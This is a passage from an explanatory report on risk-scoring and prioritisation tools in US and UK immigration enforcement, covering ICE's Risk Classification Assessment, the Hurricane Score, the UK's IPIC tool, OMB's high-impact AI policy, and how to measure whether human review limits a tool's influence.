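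Officers overrode detention recommendations slightly more often after June 5 than before. But supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone, so in this case a second human review made it harder to correct the software's recommendation.

The pattern is unusual among officials who use such tools. In one set of criminal bail cases that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations, roughly the reverse of what ICE officers did. He suggests that ICE officers may be less willing to override a detention recommendation because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

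The requirement to justify disagreement could also contribute. Officers have to write a justification, which a superior will read, only when they depart from the RCA's recommendation. Some officers might have thought a person posed no risk but left the recommendation in place to avoid writing one. In those cases, the output would have determined the decision even though the officer disagreed with it.

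### Other explanations for the drop

The timing rules out many other explanations. President Trump had taken office in January 2017 and wanted more detention, but a change in political mood would not usually halve releases on a particular day in June. The people ICE was arresting were also unlikely to have become much more dangerous from one day to the next.

An instruction issued on the same day as the update would be harder to rule out. ICE headquarters had emailed field offices to explain the scoring changes in 2014 and 2015, and it may well have done the same in 2017. Officers who read that leadership no longer wanted the RCA to recommend release might have released fewer people whatever the software displayed. The email would then account for part of the drop. If it went out some weeks before or after the update, the timing would help separate its effect from that of the software.

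Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analyzed 33,413 cases from ICE's New York City office between 2013 and 2019. They found that officers began dissenting from the RCA's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed. In their account, the June update formalized a no-release policy that officers had already started to apply.

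This doesn't undermine the national result. If officers had already stopped releasing people by June, the update would have had few releases left to prevent, and the rate would not have fallen by half. But the total effect of the new administration's policy was probably larger than the drop on June 5, because the 10% rate before the drop already reflected any decline between February and June.

The study also can't separate the effects of the update's different parts. ICE changed how the RCA scored flight risk at the same time as it removed the release recommendation and cut referrals. Officers may have responded to seeing "high" next to a person's name, to the word "detain", or to both. Because the data lack demographic information, the study can't show whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

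Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters report that the rate of detention of people with no criminal history tripled after ICE removed the release recommendation. The software change can't explain most of that increase. If ICE was already detaining people in about 90% of decisions, a rise to 95% would increase the number detained by only about 6%. The tripling probably came mainly from ICE arresting many more people without criminal records.

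### A policy inside the software

Hausman describes the 2017 update as a policy change that ICE made through software. On this view, officials had decided to detain more people and used the RCA to apply that decision in every field office at once, not to persuade officers that people were riskier than they had thought.

The tool's history supports this view. ICE changed the rules in 2014 to fit officers' habits and in 2015 to fit the administration's priorities. Neither of these earlier revisions seems to have followed new evidence about who absconded or committed crimes. According to the abstract of *Punishing with Impunity*, an article based on several RCA datasets, officers' punitive use of detention defeated the attempt to reform detention from above.

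But the software may still have mattered. If ICE had announced the same policy in a memo, officers might have ignored it, misunderstood it, or applied it only in some offices. A change to the RCA reached each officer at the moment of decision and made detention the choice that needed no explanation. It was also less visible. A memo ordering officers not to release low-risk people would have been easy to challenge, because the regulations on discretionary detention call for a decision about each individual. The RCA still gave everyone a separate score, so it looked like an individual assessment even though it could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

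The RCA correctly applied rules that officials wrote, so blaming "the algorithm" for these detentions is misleading.

### New York and Velesaca v. Decker

The New York records became public through the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which asked ICE for information about the RCA in July 2018 and sued that December after getting almost no response.

The RCA was meant to protect vulnerable people. By 2019, ICE's New York office was detaining without bond about 85% of people with a recorded special vulnerability, according to Koulish and Evans. The law required ICE to detain some of these people. About 35% of everyone in the New York data fell under mandatory detention, so the law explains part of the office's high detention rate but probably not most of it.

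In 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, brought a class action, Velesaca v. Decker, accusing ICE's New York office of refusing to release almost anyone, whatever their circumstances. That spring Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy and ordered the office to make individual custody decisions.

An order of this kind is difficult to enforce through release rates alone. An office could consider each case and still detain nearly everyone, particularly if its officers start from a screen that recommends detention. A court would need to see the officers' reasons in individual cases to check compliance.

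### When the law leaves nothing to recommend

In July 2025 ICE told its staff that detention was now mandatory for most people who had entered the country without inspection. For decades the government had generally treated such people as eligible for bond under section 1226(a) if it arrested them long after they crossed the border. The new guidance placed them under section 1225, which requires detention for certain people "seeking admission", and allowed ICE to release them only on parole, which is discretionary permission to be in the country.

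The Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the same reading that September in Matter of Yajure Hurtado. It held that immigration judges have no authority to grant bond to people who are present without having been admitted. So even with the lowest possible RCA score, Rosa could lose both her chance of release by ICE and her chance to ask a judge for it.

Federal judges have mostly disagreed with the government. By early January 2026, more than 300 had ruled against the policy in over 1,600 cases, according to Politico reporting that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes. In California, Judge Sunshine Sykes certified a nationwide class, declared the policy unlawful and later set aside Yajure Hurtado. In March the Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended her ruling on Yajure Hurtado, and suspended most of her earlier ruling outside the Central District of California.

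Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) reports that nine appeals courts have ruled against the policy and two, the Fifth and Eighth Circuits, have upheld it. The Supreme Court agreed on October 1, 2026, to resolve the split in Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha. Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian, entered without documents in 2005, applied for asylum in 2016 and had a work permit when ICE detained him in 2025. A judge gave him a bond hearing, and he eventually left detention. The Second Circuit agreed that the law did not require ICE to hold him.

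The government relies mainly on the text of the law, which treats anyone present without admission as an "applicant for admission". The Fifth and Eighth Circuits held that every such applicant is also "seeking admission", even after 20 years in the country. The Second Circuit replied that Congress would not have ordered the detention of millions of people so indirectly.

Until the Supreme Court rules, a person's right to a bond hearing can depend on where ICE holds them. Someone held in New York can seek a hearing under the Second Circuit's decision, but the Fifth Circuit has ruled against that right in Texas. Even there, at least one federal judge has ordered a man's release on constitutional grounds, because ICE had detained him without the individual assessment of danger and flight risk that its Risk Classification Assessment is supposed to provide.

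The Court will also decide whether people in deportation proceedings because of criminal convictions or alleged ties to terrorism can get a bond hearing if their detention becomes unreasonably long, according to Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*. The RCA could never recommend release for this group.

It is unclear how ICE uses the RCA under the 2025 policy. The tool could still affect release decisions for people who entered lawfully and then lost their status, such as the man on Pine Street who overstayed his visa, because they remain eligible for discretionary release unless another rule requires detention. For people whom ICE must detain, such as Rosa, the RCA has historically recommended a security level, so a high danger score could still affect where she is held.

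If the Supreme Court rejects the government's reading, ICE officers will again have to decide whether to release people like Rosa. If the RCA still follows the 2017 rules, it will not be able to recommend release. Rosa could then ask an immigration judge for bond, but the judge would not normally see her RCA scores or know whether the officer had wanted to release her.

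## Ranking people who are not detained: the Hurricane Score and the UK's IPIC tool

If ICE releases someone like Rosa, it can still supervise her through the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program (ISAP). People in the program must check in with ICE, and some wear GPS ankle monitors. Officers periodically review each case and decide whether to tighten or relax the supervision. From February 2019, they could consult the Hurricane Score during these reviews. It rated a person's likelihood of absconding from 1 to 5.

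Officials chose the points in the Risk Classification Assessment, whereas the Hurricane Score came from a model trained on the records of people ICE had already supervised. The agency's earlier decisions could therefore influence its later ones.

### What went into the score

ICE built the model in-house and trained it on closed ISAP cases to find patterns associated with past absconding, according to DHS's inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*. During a review, an analyst or officer entered what ICE already knew about the person, and the model returned a score. DHS describes the inputs only broadly, as case management details and the person's actions, but names sex and age as demographic variables.

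Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, gave more detail in a letter to Just Futures Law, the group that later sued over ELITE. Fortune (2024) reported that he named the number of violations, the length of time in the program and whether the person had a travel document as factors. The published descriptions do not give the weights, so a valid passport might have raised Rosa's score because it would help her leave, or lowered it because people who keep their papers in order tend to comply.

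DHS calls the model "quasi-binomial", which usually means a form of logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, *t*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose, using invented weights, that the total starts at −3, rises by 0.8 for each violation and falls by 0.3 for each year in the program. After a year without violations, Rosa's total would be −3.3 and her probability of absconding about 4%. Two violations in that year would raise the total to −1.7 and the probability to about 15%. With weights like these, a few recorded violations could outweigh a long period of compliance.

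The model produced a score, not a percentage, and DHS has not explained where the cutoffs between scores were. If ICE gave a 5 to the riskiest fifth of people, someone would always get a 5, even if nearly everyone was complying. The number of 5s could rise or fall if a 5 instead meant a fixed probability.

Most people with the highest score, 5, may also have been likely to comply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people would abscond within a year, and that the model gives a 5 to 200 people, including 50 of those 100. The score would be informative, because 25% of people with a 5 would abscond, compared with about 6% of everyone else. But the other 150 people with a 5 would not abscond, and ICE might still put ankle monitors on them. DHS warned that false positives could lead to stricter requirements if officers relied on the score as a primary factor.

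### Learning from earlier supervision

Two equally careful men might each have a 2% chance of missing any given check-in, while ICE requires one to check in every week and the other every three months. Over a year, the chance of at least one missed check-in is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%, for the first man and 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, for the second. If ICE records each missed check-in as a violation, the first man will probably get the higher score. An officer who sees that score may keep him on weekly check-ins, which will produce more violations.

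The same problem can affect the outcome the model was trained to predict. Fortune described the score as the risk that someone will fail to check in, while DHS's entry uses "abscond" without defining it. If the training data counted one missed check-in as absconding, a man whose phone broke would be recorded the same way as a man who had disappeared.

Past supervision could also make scores too low. Suppose officers put ankle monitors on people they thought likely to flee, and the monitors stopped most of them from fleeing. The old records would then contain few cases of such people absconding. A model that ignored the monitors could give low scores to similar people, and officers might then remove their monitors.

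Using only closed cases creates another problem, because absconding may close a case long before a court would have finished with it. Suppose 1,000 people enter the program in the same month. Two years later, 60 have absconded, 140 have completed their cases and 800 are still under supervision. Among the closed cases, 30% ended in absconding, but only 6% of the whole group has absconded so far.

Statisticians can correct for all of these problems, for example by counting violations per scheduled check-in or by including the level of monitoring in the model. DHS reports that ICE tested the score before deployment and monitored it afterwards, but its entry does not contain the results or mention any of these corrections.

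### Monitoring, case priority and detention

The main use DHS describes for the score is helping officers decide whether to change a person's case management and monitoring technology. DHS also lists better allocation of staff time as an expected benefit, so officers could have used scores to decide which cases needed the most attention. DHS does not list returning people to detention as a use, although Hysen's letter referred more broadly to decisions about a person's case.

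Officers calculated the Hurricane Score only for people already in the supervision program, so it could not have determined their initial release. Advocacy groups have described a larger role for it. Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024) groups it with the Risk Classification Assessment as tools that determine whether people are released or set the terms of their electronic surveillance.

The Hurricane Score could still have led to detention indirectly. An officer might put an ankle monitor on someone because of a high score, the monitor might record a violation, and ICE might detain the person for it. The file would list a real violation as the reason for detention, even though there would have been nothing to record without the monitor.

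ICE has been detaining people again after their release. Lartey (2026), in *From Courthouse Arrests to ‘Re-Detentions,’ ICE’s Tactics Test Legal Limits*, reports that these arrests have led to contempt orders. But no public information connects the arrests to the Hurricane Score.

DHS also provides little evidence about the use it does describe. Its entry states that officers "may then consider this score" with many other factors, which is evidence only that the score was available to them. DHS gives no figures for how many people received each score or how often officers changed a person's supervision afterwards. It classified the score as high-impact, meaning that the score could be a principal basis for decisions, but also said it was only one factor among many.

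ICE could find out which description was more accurate if it kept the probabilities behind the scores. People just below and just above the cutoff for a 5 would have almost the same history, but officers would see a 4 for one group and a 5 for the other. If officers put ankle monitors on far more of the people just above the cutoff, the score was changing their decisions.

### Retirement without an explanation

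DHS had shut down several other AI tools by the end of 2024 but kept the Hurricane Score, as critics noted in Tech Policy Press. Its July 2026 inventory update listed the score as retired. DHS gave no reason, named no successor, and did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that her "guess" was that the score had not helped ICE as intended. She added that similar predictive models had caused controversies in other countries.

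Missing safeguards are not an obvious explanation, because DHS had already reported completing the testing, impact assessment and independent review. It had also reported that people could not appeal, citing law, operational limits or government-wide guidance.

Another possibility is that ICE had less use for a supervision score once it began treating detention as mandatory for most people who had entered without inspection. The timing fits, but no official has given this as the reason. Retiring the score does not undo earlier decisions. If an officer put an ankle monitor on someone because of a score in 2025, that person could still be wearing it.

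### The UK's recommended next action

The UK's Home Office, the department responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which ranks cases without estimating anyone's risk. It searches the records of people subject to immigration enforcement and recommends the next action for staff to consider.

Much of what is public about IPIC comes from documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, they include a data protection assessment, manuals for managers and caseworkers, and a training guide, all with redactions. Like the ELITE guide, they do not show what staff do in practice.

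The Home Office gave its own account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) describes these steps:

1. A "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions.
2. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities.
3. IPIC lists the results in order of priority, with a recommended action to consider.
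4. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.
5. If the official accepts, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens.

The tool draws on a wide range of personal data. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* lists information about detention, health and vulnerabilities, as well as data from GPS tags. Asian Lite (2024), reposting a Guardian article, adds biometric data, ethnicity and criminal convictions. The Home Office has withheld the details of its rules, so the published material does not show which of these data affect a person's place in the list.

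Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC's recommendations cover. Privacy International found references in the training material to deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets eligible European citizens keep living in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office replied that it does not use IPIC for decisions to order someone's removal, grant bail or set bail conditions.

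Both could be right, because a rule could recommend that a caseworker look at a person's bail conditions next without recommending what those conditions should be. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only identifies which case a caseworker should prioritize, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion".

The Home Office also denied that IPIC makes automated decisions or profiles people. It said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The ICO accepted this account after reading the withheld material, which gives its view some weight. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold that material. It did not rule on whether the tool complies with data protection law or study how caseworkers behave.

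### IPIC in 2026

Privacy International filed a data protection complaint with the ICO on August 18, 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may be effectively automated, and that migrants receive no coherent explanation of how the Home Office uses their data. The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, whose name suggests that it is closer in purpose to the Hurricane Score than IPIC is. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but no outcome appears to be public.

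IPIC still seems to exist. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) listed it among the AI tools that the UK was testing or using in its immigration system. This is weaker evidence than a current official description would be, particularly because the systems around IPIC have changed. The Home Office had instructed IPIC caseworkers to check the Case Information Database, which it has since shut down and replaced with Atlas, according to the Home Office's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025).

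Accurate records matter for any rule that selects people automatically. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the department over errors in a different system, the border watch list platform Helios. The Home Office had launched Helios without a proper way to report and correct errors, and people were wrongly held for extra checks, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). The reprimand does not show that IPIC has the same fault.

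### The order of cases

The order of a list can matter a great deal when there are more cases than staff can handle, even though the Home Office is right that putting a case at the top is different from deciding it. Suppose 10,000 people are eligible for a review that could lead to their removal, and a team can review 200 a month. The team will reach the person in position 150 in the first month, but will take just over two years to reach the person in position 5,000, who might by then have won an appeal or married a British citizen.

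A caseworker who examined every recommendation carefully might reject 50 of this month's 200 cases for good reasons, but she still would not see the 9,800 people ranked below them or know why they were ranked there.

The Home Office made much the same point when it argued for keeping the rules secret, warning that people who knew them could make sure their cases were "considered extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If so, a high priority can expose someone to enforcement.

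The two tools create an order in different ways:

| | Hurricane Score | IPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ranking | A model trained on closed cases | Rules that the Home Office developed |
| Output | A score from 1 to 5 | Recommended actions in order of priority |
| Main way past enforcement can affect it | Training data and recorded violations | The records that the rules search |
| If an official disagrees | No disclosed duty to explain | The official must explain |
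| Status in 2026 | Retired by July | Apparently still in use or on trial |

IPIC does not learn from past cases, so it avoids the training problems described above. It can still pass on the effects of earlier decisions. For instance, a rule that used GPS data could select only people whom the Home Office had already decided to tag.

### Reasons for rejecting, but not for accepting

Officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but they can accept one with a single click and no explanation, according to Asian Lite. Privacy International also found that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features encourage busy staff to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office declined to comment on this.

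A caseworker who doubts 15 recommendations in a day, and needs four minutes to explain each rejection, would spend an hour on explanations if she rejected them all. She could accept all 15 in a minute. But entering the accepted actions in the main casework system also takes time, and if that takes longer than writing the explanations, rejecting could be quicker overall.

Requiring officials to explain why they disagree with a tool's recommendation does not always make them follow it. ICE, for example, often overrides recommendations to release people. The requirement probably has the most influence on officials who have doubts but no strong view.

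Explanations of rejections can show managers which rules to fix, for example if 40 caseworkers reject the same kind of recommendation because the people concerned have pending appeals. Requiring an explanation for every acceptance would take much longer and might produce hundreds of copies of the same sentence.

But the arrangement leaves the least information about accepted recommendations, where a mistake would do the most harm. Two offices could each receive 1,000 recommendations, reject 100 and accept 900. Staff in the first might read every file, while staff in the second read only the 100 that looked odd and accept the rest unread. Both offices would record 100 explanations, all for rejections, so an auditor could not tell from them which office had reviewed its cases properly. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, which can show whether a rule selects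 the right records but not whether an official considered them.

The Home Office could learn much more by requiring officials to give reasons for a random 5% of the recommendations they accept, selected only after they have accepted them. Each office would have to explain 45 more decisions, and staff who had not read those files would struggle to do so.

The Hurricane Score probably left even less evidence of disagreement, because it was not a recommendation that an officer could accept or reject. If an officer left supervision unchanged for a person with a score of 5, ICE's records might show the score and the unchanged supervision, but not whether the officer had disagreed with the score or never looked at it.

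## Why human review does not show whether a tool mattered

The Home Office says that staff can reject IPIC's recommendations, and DHS says that ICE officers validate ELITE's leads. DHS concludes in its AI inventory that, because officers review a tool's output before acting on it, the output is not a principal basis for what they do.

Human review of a tool's output does not show that the tool had no influence on the decision. An officer can review every output carefully and still make decisions that she would not have made without the tool. That influence matters because federal policy requires extra safeguards only when AI output is a principal basis for a consequential decision.

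### What makes AI "high-impact"

The White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, set the current policy in memorandum M-25-21, which dates from April 2025. AI is high-impact under the memo when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For AI of this kind, an agency must:

- test it before deployment
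- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it for harmful effects
- train the people who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to do all this or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations.

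OMB presumes that AI in certain categories is high-impact. Several of these categories match ICE's tools, including risk assessments of individuals, social media monitoring, tracking people's locations, and one-to-many biometric searches in public places. An agency can decide that a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact, but it must document the decision and publish a summary of its reasons.

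OMB's presumption covers AI in those categories only when it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency has to judge how much influence a tool has before it knows whether the presumption applies. If the agency judges the influence to be small, it can skip the testing and monitoring that might have shown that judgment to be wrong.

DHS can cite a footnote in OMB's memo, under which AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. But human review does not settle whether the AI is high-impact, because OMB says on the same page that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Elsewhere in the memo, OMB warns that risks can arise even when AI only informs a decision, when it "silently declines to take an action", and when the people involved don't know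 how much it influenced them.

OMB does not define "a principal basis". The previous administration's memo used the same phrase, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that an output qualifies if it is an important factor, even if it is not the predominant one. That reading is more natural because a decision can have several principal bases.

The memo also excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which adds points from tables that officials wrote, seems to fit that description. If so, the tool with the best evidence of influence over detention decisions could not count as high-impact AI, however closely officers followed it.

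### How DHS has used the exemption

In the January 2026 inventory, FedScoop counted 51 active uses that DHS called high-impact, 108 that it called not high-impact, and 46 that it called "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* gives 55, 134 and 49 because it includes all 238 entries, not just the active ones. On either count, DHS exempted nearly half of the uses that might have needed the safeguards.

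The practice began before the current policy. In December 2024, DHS (2024) applied a similar test and decided that 39 uses affected rights or safety, while another 27 that were presumed to affect them did not. Just Security found that DHS often seemed to treat human review as enough to exempt a tool. For example, DHS decided that a border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles did not affect rights because an agent reviews what it detects. But the purpose of detecting people is to send agents to find and detain them.

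For most of the exempt uses in 2026, FedScoop reports, DHS's explanation was that the technology supports decisions and is not the principal basis for them. It did not apply this reasoning consistently. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a CBP tool that searches for people's online accounts, and DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes the Palantir service that summarizes tips. The table compares them with two tools from earlier sections:

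| Tool | Human role that DHS describes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Officers review and validate the leads | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| CBP's social media tool | Staff review the results, which are never the sole basis for action | High-impact |
| Hurricane Score | Officers may consider the score along with many other factors | High-impact |
| ICE's tip processing | Analysts see a summary, then review the tip's details | Not high-impact |

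People review the output of all four tools, so human review can't explain why DHS classifies only two as high-impact. The classification might depend on how close an output comes to a judgment about a person. That would distinguish the Hurricane Score, which rates someone's risk of absconding, from ELITE's language models, which extract addresses. It wouldn't explain the classification of the CBP tool, which gives analysts possible matches and new phone numbers or email addresses to check, because those seem no closer to a final decision than a home address.

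DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, months after the April deadline. It filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but FedScoop found that CBP had also downgraded Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". CBP gave no reason and deleted what it had reported about the tool's safeguards. Unless DHS published its reasons elsewhere, this seems to break OMB's rule on explaining such decisions. DHS did explain why it downgraded a second tool, which uses facial recognition to screen visa applications, again saying that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.

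In the update, DHS also moved one tool in the other direction, raising the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine" to high-impact and describing its safeguards. It disclosed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool, which staff use in immigration interviews, since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed that tool as not yet deployed. In 2024 DHS had decided that what appears to be the same tool did not affect rights, partly because staff would not rely on it alone for vital material.

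Both the classifications and the safeguards depend on DHS's own account of its tools. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, August 2026) reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. It also cites a finding by DHS's inspector general that the department had not done enough, including documenting its tests, to show that its AI complied with the required safeguards. An inventory entry that reports completed testing is therefore only modest evidence that the tests were adequate.

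### What reviewers can catch

DHS still has a reasonable case for giving weight to human review. A person can notice mistakes that software misses, as when a reviewer read a man's immigration file and worked out that he had become a citizen through his father. Officers also have information that a tool lacks. And if every output an officer glanced at counted as a principal basis, agencies would have to assess minor tools, which would leave less time for assessing face recognition.

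*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on child welfare hotlines that supports this view. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In one study, they were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In another, at Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's judgment narrowed the gap to 9%.

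But reviewers do not always have the time or freedom to do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight. One is that people whose employer measures their output can override a tool without harming their careers. An officer on JB's team in Oregon, with a goal of eight arrests a day, would have had to replace every lead he rejected.

Even effective review does not show that the tool had little influence. If an officer rejects 60 of 100 recommendations, she has affected those 60 cases, but the tool could still be the reason she approved the other 40.

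### The same officer without the output

An output mattered to a decision, or was decisive, if the same officer, dealing with the same person at the same time, would have decided differently without it. For a decision about detention, there are four possibilities:

| With the output | Without the output | Effect of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | Detain | None |
| Detain | Release | The person is in detention because of it |
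| Release | Detain | The person is free because of it |
| Release | Release | None |

The officer makes only one of these decisions. If she saw the output and detained the man, the case belongs in one of the first two rows, and nobody can observe which. A record that she reviewed the output carefully doesn't show which row is right, because she could have done so in either case. Researchers instead compare groups. If two groups of people are alike except that officers saw the output for only one of them, the difference in detention rates is an estimate of the output's average effect.

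This counterfactual test differs from OMB's definition. Suppose a face match and a fingerprint match both identify a man with a removal order. Either would have been enough for an officer to arrest him, so neither was decisive, but together they are the main basis for the arrest. In a close case, a minor detail can tip the decision without being its main basis. The test therefore can't settle every classification, but when an agency says a tool only supports decisions officers would make anyway, it can show whether that is true.

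"Without the output" also needs a definition. An officer who loses her address tool might search older databases, ask a colleague or give up. The tool's effect depends on which she would have done, and her alternative can make a very large difference when the tool determines whose files she reads.

### A hundred names from a thousand

Suppose ICE has records on 1,000 people, and an officer has time to read 100 files. A tool selects 100 of them. She reads all 100 files, rejects 60 people and approves 40 for arrest.

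She has examined every output and rejected most of them. Whether those 40 people would have faced arrest without the tool still depends on how she would otherwise have chosen which files to read. Suppose that she would have approved 90 of the other 900 people if she had read their files, and that the tool does not affect how she judges a file once she reads it.

| How she would choose files without the tool | Files read | How many of the 40 she would still approve | Other people she would approve |
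|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 4 | 9 |
| From an older list that shares 70 names with the tool's | 100 | 28 | 3 |
| She would have time to read them all | 1,000 | 40 | 90 |

If she chose files at random, she would have a one in ten chance of reading each of the 40 people's files, so on average she would approve only four of them. The other 36 face arrest because of the tool. She would also approve nine people whose files she does not see when she uses the tool. With the older list, assuming that the 40 are spread evenly through the tool's 100 names, the tool accounts for 12 of the 40 approvals. In the last row it accounts for none of them, but it spares 90 other people.

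This influence on whom an officer considers is the selection effect. A tool can also influence what she decides about the people she considers, which is the reviewer effect. Suppose that ten of the 40 were borderline cases that she approved only because a high score made them look worse. If an auditor gave her the same 100 files without the scores, she would approve 30, and the auditor would discover the reviewer effect. The auditor would learn nothing about the selection effect, because the tool would still have chosen the files.

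ICE's tip processing could have a selection effect of this kind. The software summarizes each tip and recommends a category for it. DHS says this helps staff "more quickly identify and action tips recommended for urgent case categories". DHS does not explain in its entry why the tool is not high-impact.

According to Mackler, ICE plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to look for leads on social media and has bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. She objects that 30 people cannot meaningfully review that many posts. If each read 500 a day, together they would see 15,000, or about one in every 530,000. Even if they reviewed those posts very well, the software would do nearly all of the selecting when they search for new leads. The comparison exaggerates the platform's role if the contractors mostly look up people whom ICE has already named.

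### Experiments with scores and reviewers

Most experiments on human oversight measure only the reviewer effect, because a person decides every case, with or without a score. Their results vary widely.

Lee and colleagues report an experiment in which the scores shown to admissions officers barely mattered. They worked with a selective U.S. university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle, when test scores were optional. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score to show.

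On average, a more favorable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models' scores differed substantially. The design also captured part of any effect the scores had on selection, because officers could use them to decide which applications to read early or examine more closely.

This is strong evidence that experts can see a score and not let it sway them, but it may not apply to immigration officers. Admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and school records to read, and no applicant advanced or dropped out because of a score alone. An ICE officer looking at an address may have little besides the score to judge whether it is current. The experiment also compared one score with another, so it can't show how decisions would have changed if the admissions officers had seen no score.

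An older trial did test that. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to require cash. From 2017 to 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores, for every case, but gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

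Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect. The share of people who received a signature bond was almost the same in both groups:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |
| Women | 155 of 196 (79.1%) | 171 of 204 (83.8%) |
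| Men | 550 of 747 (73.6%) | 534 of 744 (71.8%) |

The overall difference of 0.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The average can also be near zero because changes in individual cases offset each other. The PSA may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high risk scores, and these effects would partly cancel out. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive, and the differences between men and women in the table could be due to chance.

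The trial also shows why agreement with a tool is poor evidence of influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Judges who never saw it might have made the recommended decision just as often. Measuring the PSA's influence requires a comparison with cases where the judge did not see it.

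Other experiments have found more deference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, to a 1999 aviation experiment. With the automation running, participants checked other information less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Lee and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. But laboratory effects can be small. In one study that *Man and machine* describes, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice.

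A tool's influence can also fade. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when the state introduced a risk tool, then moved back toward their earlier practices. In Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the scores less over time. A trial in a tool's first month could therefore overstate its long-term effect, and one that began after years of use could miss its early effect.

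When the Risk Classification Assessment stopped recommending release in 2017, releases by ICE officers fell by half. Unlike the college scores, that tool recommended a specific action, and officers had to justify any departure from the recommendation to a supervisor. These features may explain why ICE officers responded differently, although no experiment has tested them on immigration officers. Reviewers ignore tools in some settings and defer to them in others, so DHS can't infer a tool's influence from the fact that someone reviews its output. It would have to measure that influence in its own offices.

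### Logs of searches, overrides and time

An agency could begin with records it may already have. A useful log would contain what the tool displayed, when the officer opened it, when she decided, and whether she departed from a recommendation. The agency could use the times to find reviews that were too short to be real, such as when an officer approved a 12-page file eight seconds after opening it.

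A low override rate could mean that officers defer to the tool, that the tool is usually right, or that the agency has adjusted it to match what officers already do, as ICE did with the Risk Classification Assessment in 2014.

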